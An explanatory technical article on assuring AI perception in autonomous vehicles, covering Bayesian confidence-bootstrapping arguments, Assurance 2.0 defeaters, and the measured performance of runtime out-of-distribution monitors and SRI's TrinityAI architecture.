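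Let c be the confidence, before any testing, that the system has no faults that could cause a failure. The system then completes a test of some length without failing. If it is faulty, it had some probability s of surviving that test, and its probability of surviving the test and then ten times as much use is s¹¹. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system survives the further use is

P = (c + (1 − c)·s¹¹) / (c + (1 − c)·s)

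Nobody knows s, so the method assumes the worst value. A system that fails often would probably have failed the test, and one that fails very rarely will probably survive the further use too, so the worst value lies in between. For c = 0.9 it is about 0.78, which gives P = 93 percent. Rushby concludes that 90 percent confidence from assurance, plus a failure-free record, justifies about ten times as much further use. He says that without that confidence, one can barely expect the system to survive as long again.

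The operator can then repeat the step, a process Rushby calls bootstrapping. Starting from 3 million failure-free miles, three rounds that each add ten times the miles accumulated so far would bring the total to about 4 billion. Rushby considers this the best explanation of how assurance works in practice.

The result depends heavily on c. A system without faults never fails, so 90 percent confidence in the design (c = 0.9) already implies at least a 90 percent chance of surviving any amount of use, and the test raises that only to 93 percent. If c is 0.5, the worst-case result falls to 60 percent. Neither the 2020 paper nor the slides propose a value for c. If an engineer had 90 percent confidence in each of the five premises, the doubts could add up to 50 percent, so the argument would guarantee a c of only 0.5. To guarantee a c of 0.9, the engineer would need 98 percent confidence in each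 premise, which the objections above make hard to justify.

The safety argument is also harder to make for cars. Rushby does not expect them to have a failure-free record, or expect as much initial confidence in them as in conventional systems. He calls the whole proposal "highly speculative".

### Defeaters and a smaller role for prediction

Rushby's later work with Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, offers a more systematic way to handle such objections. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby called for assurance cases built from deductive steps, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, even if that requires more evidence. Jha, Rushby and Shankar thought their own argument could take this form because predictive processing divides the possible situations into cases. They left the search for defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, for later.

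In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe how a reviewer who distrusts a step in the argument can attach a doubt to it, called a defeater. The doubt can be as vague as a sense that something is missing. If an investigation confirms it, the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the problem as a residual risk if it is small enough. If the investigation refutes it, the record stays in the case for later reviewers. Until the doubt is resolved, the supporting software, Clarissa, treats the step as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The procedure is partly meant to counter confirmation bias. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change the verdict.

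In their worked example, a reviewer suspects that the developers divided a problem into cases and overlooked one. The rare but persistent perception fault raises the same doubt about the 2020 argument. The red-car problem is a defeater for the premise about small prediction errors, and testers would try to refute that defeater with the simulation comparison. The possibility that the simulation shares the fault is a second-level defeater, because it challenges that refutation. Under Clarissa's rules, the claim that the vehicle is safe remains unsupported while any of these doubts is open. A case with no open doubts still needs more scrutiny, because Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, also assess its logic, probabilities and residual risks.

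In the dependability paper, Bloomfield and Rushby applied their standards to AI and gave up much of what the 2020 argument had claimed. They concluded that no one can assure a guard that shares the main system's model, although the 2020 paper had preferred such a guard. They expect predictive processing to provide only modest confidence, and its role is now to reduce how often the system has to fall back on a separately assured backup. They also describe assured perception as a neglected research topic.

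In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat AI components as untrusted black boxes that need external checks while they run. They concede that the checker may also need AI to perceive its surroundings, so the original problem remains. Others have applied the Assurance 2.0 method outside vehicles. On its home page, Bloomfield and Rushby point to a recent review in which Arcadia Impact used the method to examine Google DeepMind's safety case about dangerous capabilities in language models.

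### A rival that measures one property at a time

Asaadi and colleagues presented a different approach at the same 2020 conference, also with funding from Assured Autonomy. While the system runs, they calculate the probability that it has one specific property. Their example is an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway, and the property is that its true distance from the centreline stays below 2 m. A neural network estimates this distance from camera images, and a conventional controller steers.

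The team calculates the probability with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. It divides the runway's width into nine intervals and estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each, based on the current image, the neural network's earlier estimates, the aircraft's previous position and a check for unfamiliar images. It can also forecast about two seconds ahead. If the probability that the aircraft is at least 2 m off the centreline reaches 30 percent, the system treats the safety claim as false and can slow or stop the aircraft. The team chose 30 percent by engineering judgement, to balance the risk of leaving the runway against that of stopping too often.

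The researchers tested the method in simulation, under conditions not used to develop either model. In one test, a neural network trained only in clear weather was used under an overcast sky. The network's own estimates identified 1 percent of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centreline, while the Bayesian model identified 99 percent. The Bayesian model also raised false alarms in 20 percent of the cases in which the aircraft was within the limit.

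The SRI sketch has no comparable figure that anyone can check against the truth. But Asaadi and colleagues cover only one property and leave out even obstacles on the runway. They trained their Bayesian model on about 37,000 simulated images, and it relies on the same camera as the neural network, so the two could share a fault. They acknowledge that their validation is not exhaustive and that they struggled to obtain enough useful data. They point out that a Kalman filter is a special case of a dynamic Bayesian network, so the two approaches are mathematically related. Engineers could use such probabilities as evidence for parts of a car's world model, but they would have to define and test a probability for every property that matters to safety.

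## What the experiments tested and found

Jha, Rushby and Shankar wrote that their 2020 paper, *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, offers "neither mathematics nor a case study", but that they were working on a case study and hoped to report on it soon. Rushby wrote in his July 2022 slides that the approach still needed experimental validation, but that Jha and others now had some. Rushby's web page for the paper links to newer slides and a video but no case study, and nobody seems to have published a test of the whole architecture in a real or simulated car. The published experiments cover individual parts, mostly detectors that could provide the surprise signal.

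### Two distances for one image

*Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (2022), by Roy, Cobb and three colleagues including Jha, came closest to testing the 2020 design. They built a two-layer monitor that checks the decisions of an existing neural network.

The first layer checks whether an image resembles the training images of the class that the network has assigned to it. It uses the network's features, which are the numbers the network calculates just before its final decision. For each class, the researchers record the features' mean μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how they usually vary. The distance of a new image with features f is then

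d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the normal spread. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 unit, another has a standard deviation of 5, and the two are unrelated. A deviation of 5 units in the first feature gives a distance of 5, but the same deviation in the second gives a distance of only 1.

The researchers calculate a second distance the same way from attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision. Attributions can reveal that a network reached an ordinary answer for unusual reasons. Jha reported in summer school slides titled *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI* that masking a few of the most influential features in an adversarial image changes the network's decision.

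The monitor flags an image if either distance exceeds the 95th percentile for the training images. Each test flags 5 percent of the training images, so together they flag between 5 and 10 percent.

To compare this layer with earlier methods, the team used three image collections: CIFAR-10 (small pictures of animals and vehicles), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and ImageNet (a broad range of photographs). They trained a network on one collection and then tested whether the monitor could detect images from another. The true negative rate in the table is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor detects when it accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. The earlier method also uses Mahalanobis distance, but without attributions.

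| Training images (network) | Unfamiliar images | Earlier Mahalanobis method | With attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet50) | SVHN | 72.89% | 83.68% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet50) | ImageNet | 94.26% | 94.58% |
| CIFAR-10 (WideResNet) | SVHN | 85.86% | 86.86% |
| SVHN (DenseNet) | ImageNet | 99.85% | 97.62% |
| SVHN (DenseNet) | CIFAR-10 | 97.03% | 93.54% |

The new layer was clearly better in one comparison, about equal in two and worse in two. One possible reason for the worse results is that either distance can raise an alarm. Both thresholds therefore have to be looser to keep accepting 95 percent of familiar images, which reduces detection if the second distance adds little information. Even in the comparison where it was clearly better, the new layer accepted about one in six house numbers as an ordinary picture of an animal or vehicle. An overturned truck among upright ones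 would be a much subtler anomaly than a house number.

In 2020, Jha, Rushby and Shankar thought it prudent to use detectors of this general type, but wrote that such detectors "do not contribute greatly to assurance".

### Objects out of context

The second layer checks for familiar objects in unlikely surroundings, such as an elephant in a living room. It represents a scene as a graph, with a node for each object and links between them. One neural network predicts each object's label from the visual features of the object and its neighbours. A second network adds context, using the neighbours' labels, positions and sizes. If an object's label is improbable given the rest of the scene, the monitor records it as surprising.

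The team made 106,060 test images by pasting objects into photographs where they did not belong. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen misplaced object a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The full second layer scored 0.980 and the version without the context network scored 0.589. A simple baseline, which treats low confidence in a label as a sign of misplacement, scored 0.043.

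That last figure means that the baseline ranked the objects almost perfectly backwards. Reversing its score, so that high confidence counts as suspicious, would give an AUC of about 0.957, nearly as good as the graph network's 0.980. The network that supplied the confidence scores evidently gave higher scores to the pasted objects than to the ordinary ones. This may be because the pasted objects were large and complete, while real scenes contain many small or partly hidden ones. If so, a detector could do well on these images without using context, and the 0.980 is weaker evidence than it appears.

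Acharya, Roy and colleagues (2022) reported the same three scores in *Detecting Out-Of-Context Objects Using Graph Context Reasoning Network* and explained that the best one came from giving the graph network the correct outline box and label for every object. When the software had to predict the labels itself, the AUC fell to 0.897, and when it also had to find the objects, it fell to 0.771. A car has to find and label objects itself, so 0.771 is the relevant figure. With that AUC, the monitor would rate an ordinary object as more out of place than a misplaced one in about 23 of every 100 pairs.

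The researchers also tested on 11,155 computer-generated indoor scenes made by another group. The AUC was 0.709 with correct boxes and labels, and 0.587 with predicted labels. The confidence baseline scored 0.402, or 0.598 if reversed, so the reversal is much weaker on these images. The network had more difficulty with objects of the wrong size than with objects of the wrong kind. It missed an oversized laptop and an oversized backpack, apparently because a flat image loses much of the information about real size.

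Another result is relevant to the premise that Level 2 reasoning only adds caution. The network labelled 98 percent of ordinary objects correctly with context and 77 percent without it. For misplaced objects, context reduced accuracy from 69 percent to 30 percent. Context helps a system notice that an object is odd but often leads it to misidentify the object. A system that used context to overrule its detector could misidentify a cyclist on a freeway in the same way.

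Roy and colleagues tested the two layers separately and only on still images. Neither test included the predictive loop central to the 2020 proposal. Their paper lists funding from the Army and the National Science Foundation, but not the DARPA contract. The 2020 paper lists the DARPA contract along with the same Army agreement and one of the same foundation grants.

### A guarantee about false alarms

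A sequence of images can be wrong even when every image in it looks normal. A frozen camera, for example, keeps sending the same plausible picture. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with a detector that examines short clips. Jha and Roy co-authored the paper, which was presented at a conference on cyber-physical systems in 2023.

The researchers take 16-frame clips of ordinary driving and double the speed, shuffle the frames, reverse them, reverse only the second half, or leave the clip unchanged. They then train a neural network to identify which of these five options they applied. The network learns how ordinary driving looks over time, so it usually makes larger errors on unfamiliar clips.

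To decide whether an error is suspiciously large, CODiT uses conformal prediction, which compares it with the errors on a separate set of ordinary clips. If there are N of these calibration clips and k of them have errors at least as large as the new clip's, the new clip's p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (N + 1)

A low p-value means that few ordinary clips look as strange as the one being tested. In the simulated driving tests N was 13, so p could never fall below 1/14, or about 7 percent, and a single comparison could not justify an alarm under a 5 percent limit. CODiT repeats the comparison with 20 randomly chosen changes and combines the results by Fisher's method. For two p-values with product t, the combined value is t(1 − ln t). Two values of 1/14 give 3.2 percent, which is low enough for an alarm.

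The team recorded simulated drives in clear daylight and used image-editing software to add rain, fog, snow or darkness. The table gives the share of altered clips that the detectors caught, as reported in *CODiT*. The paper gives both 90 and 95 percent as the share of ordinary clips that the detectors accepted in this comparison.

| Condition | Best of three earlier detectors | CODiT |
|---|---|---|
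| Rain | 81.00% | 98.57% |
| Fog | 28.01% | 98.05% |
| Snow | 99.69% | 86.47% |
| Night | 71.90% | 94.55% |

CODiT also outperformed an earlier video detector on frozen-camera clips and on real recordings of cars skidding. One prediction took about 0.003 seconds, so 20 in a row would take about 0.06 seconds. That seems fast enough for use in a car.

A theorem shows that when a clip comes from the same distribution as the training data, the probability that CODiT raises a false alarm is at most ε, a limit the engineer chooses. The theorem does not limit how many unfamiliar clips CODiT misses. A program that ignored the camera and raised an alarm at random 5 percent of the time would satisfy the limit with ε = 0.05 but miss 95 percent of unfamiliar clips.

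This happened in tests of one of the earlier detectors. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) used conformal prediction to control false alarms and reported very few of them in simulation. In the CODiT team's weather tests, this detector found between 0 and 2.3 percent of the altered clips. The CODiT team had not developed the detector, but it was promoting a rival.

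Even for false alarms, the theorem covers only one clip at a time. A guarantee for a whole drive would need a new calibration set for every clip, which would take too much computation. CODiT therefore reuses the same sets, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the average false-alarm rate could then exceed ε. The proof also assumes that the 20 p-values are independent, which is doubtful because they all come from the same clip. In one test with a larger calibration set, the average false-alarm rate matched the limit. But at ten clips a second, a 5 percent rate would still mean a false alarm every two seconds on average.

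The 2020 safety argument assumes that the system registers surprise whenever it should, so it needs a limit on missed surprises. Conformal methods cannot provide that limit for every possible hazard, because nobody has a representative sample of unanticipated hazards. Experiments can measure detection only on the examples tested.

Jha's group has tried to improve detection by combining several kinds of score. In his slides, Jha explains that adding two scores can fail because an unfamiliar input may raise one by 1 and lower the other by 1, leaving the sum unchanged. The group instead tests each score separately and flags the input if it fails any of the tests, with corrections that keep the overall false-alarm rate below a set limit.

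Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, put more weight on avoiding missed detections. They used adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its margin of error as new results arrive, and kept training the monitor on new data. They reported that the monitor gave timely warnings and detected most of the actual problems (high recall), while losing less precision than it otherwise would have. Jha is a co-author, so the paper extends the same research and is not an independent evaluation.

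### Planning with uncertain perception

Caltech's part of ALES addressed how a planner should account for possible perception errors. According to Murray Wiki, the team planned to use chance constraints to express confidence in a learned component or its individual outputs. A chance constraint permits a plan only if the probability of breaking a safety rule stays below a chosen limit.

Suppose a car's perception system estimates that a pedestrian is 18 m ahead, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 m. A chance constraint that keeps the probability of hitting her below about 1 percent requires the car to stop within 15.7 m. But if the true standard deviation is 2 m, the same plan has about a 12 percent chance of hitting her. Perception therefore still needs to be assured, because chance constraints are reliable only if the system's error estimates are correct.

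A chance constraint also ignores how bad a failure would be. Suppose two plans each have a 1 percent chance of a collision, one at 2 m/s and the other at 15 m/s. A limit on the probability of collision treats them equally. The Caltech team also planned to use Conditional Value-at-Risk. *Risk-Aware Planning and Assignment for Ground Vehicles using Uncertain Perception* (2020), which was not part of ALES, defines it as the expected loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α is 1 percent and the loss is the speed of impact, the plans score 2 and 15 m/s, so a planner would prefer the first. With α = 1, the measure is the ordinary average, and as α approaches zero, it approaches the worst case.

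Caltech's project page describes these aims but reports no experimental results, so it does not show how well the planner worked or how it behaved when the perception system's uncertainty estimates were wrong.

### TrinityAI and later DARPA programs

SRI carried the idea into TrinityAI, an architecture that grew out of Assured Autonomy and an Army research program, according to SRI's *FLASH* project page. DARPA (2023) named SRI among the teams for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a program to combine neural networks with logical rules. SRI's funding for ANSR is $5.4 million, according to its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* page, more than twice what it received for ALES.

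ANSR was partly a response to a weakness of runtime monitors. A monitor may keep a vehicle safe by switching to a backup, but if the learned component is fragile, the monitor may switch so often that the vehicle cannot complete its mission. ANSR therefore aims to make the learned component more robust by giving it background knowledge and context.

TrinityAI has three layers. A neural network identifies objects, large multimodal models interpret the wider scene, and a logic program applies background knowledge. The higher layers predict what the lower ones should find, much as in the 2020 design. Jha recommends that each layer produce a probability distribution instead of a single answer, so the system can measure how much the layers' outputs differ.

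Jha's slides compare TrinityAI with a ResNet, a standard image-recognition network, on partly hidden objects. Without occlusion, TrinityAI classified 95.51 percent of objects correctly and the ResNet 88.65 percent. The table gives the results at 50 percent occlusion.

| Type of object | Share of objects | ResNet | TrinityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 79.17% | 93.13% |
| Cars | 43.62% | 87.33% | 94.17% |
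| People | 19.46% | 94.93% | 97.53% |
| Trucks | 12.70% | 58.94% | 82.10% |
| Motorcycles | 1.11% | 12.48% | 64.88% |
| Bicycles | 1.04% | 2.36% | 31.36% |

TrinityAI was better on every type, and its overall accuracy fell by only 2.4 percentage points under occlusion, compared with 9.5 for the ResNet. But it still misclassified more than two-thirds of the half-hidden bicycles. These errors barely affect the overall score because bicycles made up only about 1 percent of the objects. A safety case would have to treat these errors separately, since a vehicle's behaviour around a bicycle can matter more than its average accuracy.

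SRI also developed an out-of-context detector in 2025, using pretrained models with no special training for the task. On MIT-OOC, a set of test images, it scored 90.82 against 73.29 for the graph network. On SRI's own pasted images the gap was much smaller, 87.26 against 84.85. The graph network may have partly learned to recognise features of SRI's images and not just unusual contexts, which would explain the smaller gap, but the slides do not contain enough evidence to tell. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, scored below 27 on both sets when used alone.

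Jha acknowledges in the slides that "lack of quantitative reasoning is a key limitation" of the new approach. The graph network had earlier struggled with objects of the wrong size. The limitation is serious for driving because safety rules such as RSS depend on distances and speeds.

The slides also describe a monitor for driving scenes. One of its rules requires the car to brake if it is travelling above 25 mph and another car is within 25 m. The group tested whether eight vision-language models could identify the spatial relationships needed for such rules in real road images. The models had limited ability to do this without further training, but fine-tuning improved them significantly.

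SRI is also using TrinityAI in *FLASH*, a $2.1 million project under DARPA's TIAMAT program on transferring autonomous behaviour to new environments. The project represents objects by what they do or allow a machine to do, because their appearance may change between places. SRI's *Teaching machines to learn like humans could help autonomous systems* describes the goal as replacing training that requires large amounts of data with abstractions that transfer easily. That could reduce failures on unfamiliar inputs, but neither of SRI's descriptions gives test results.
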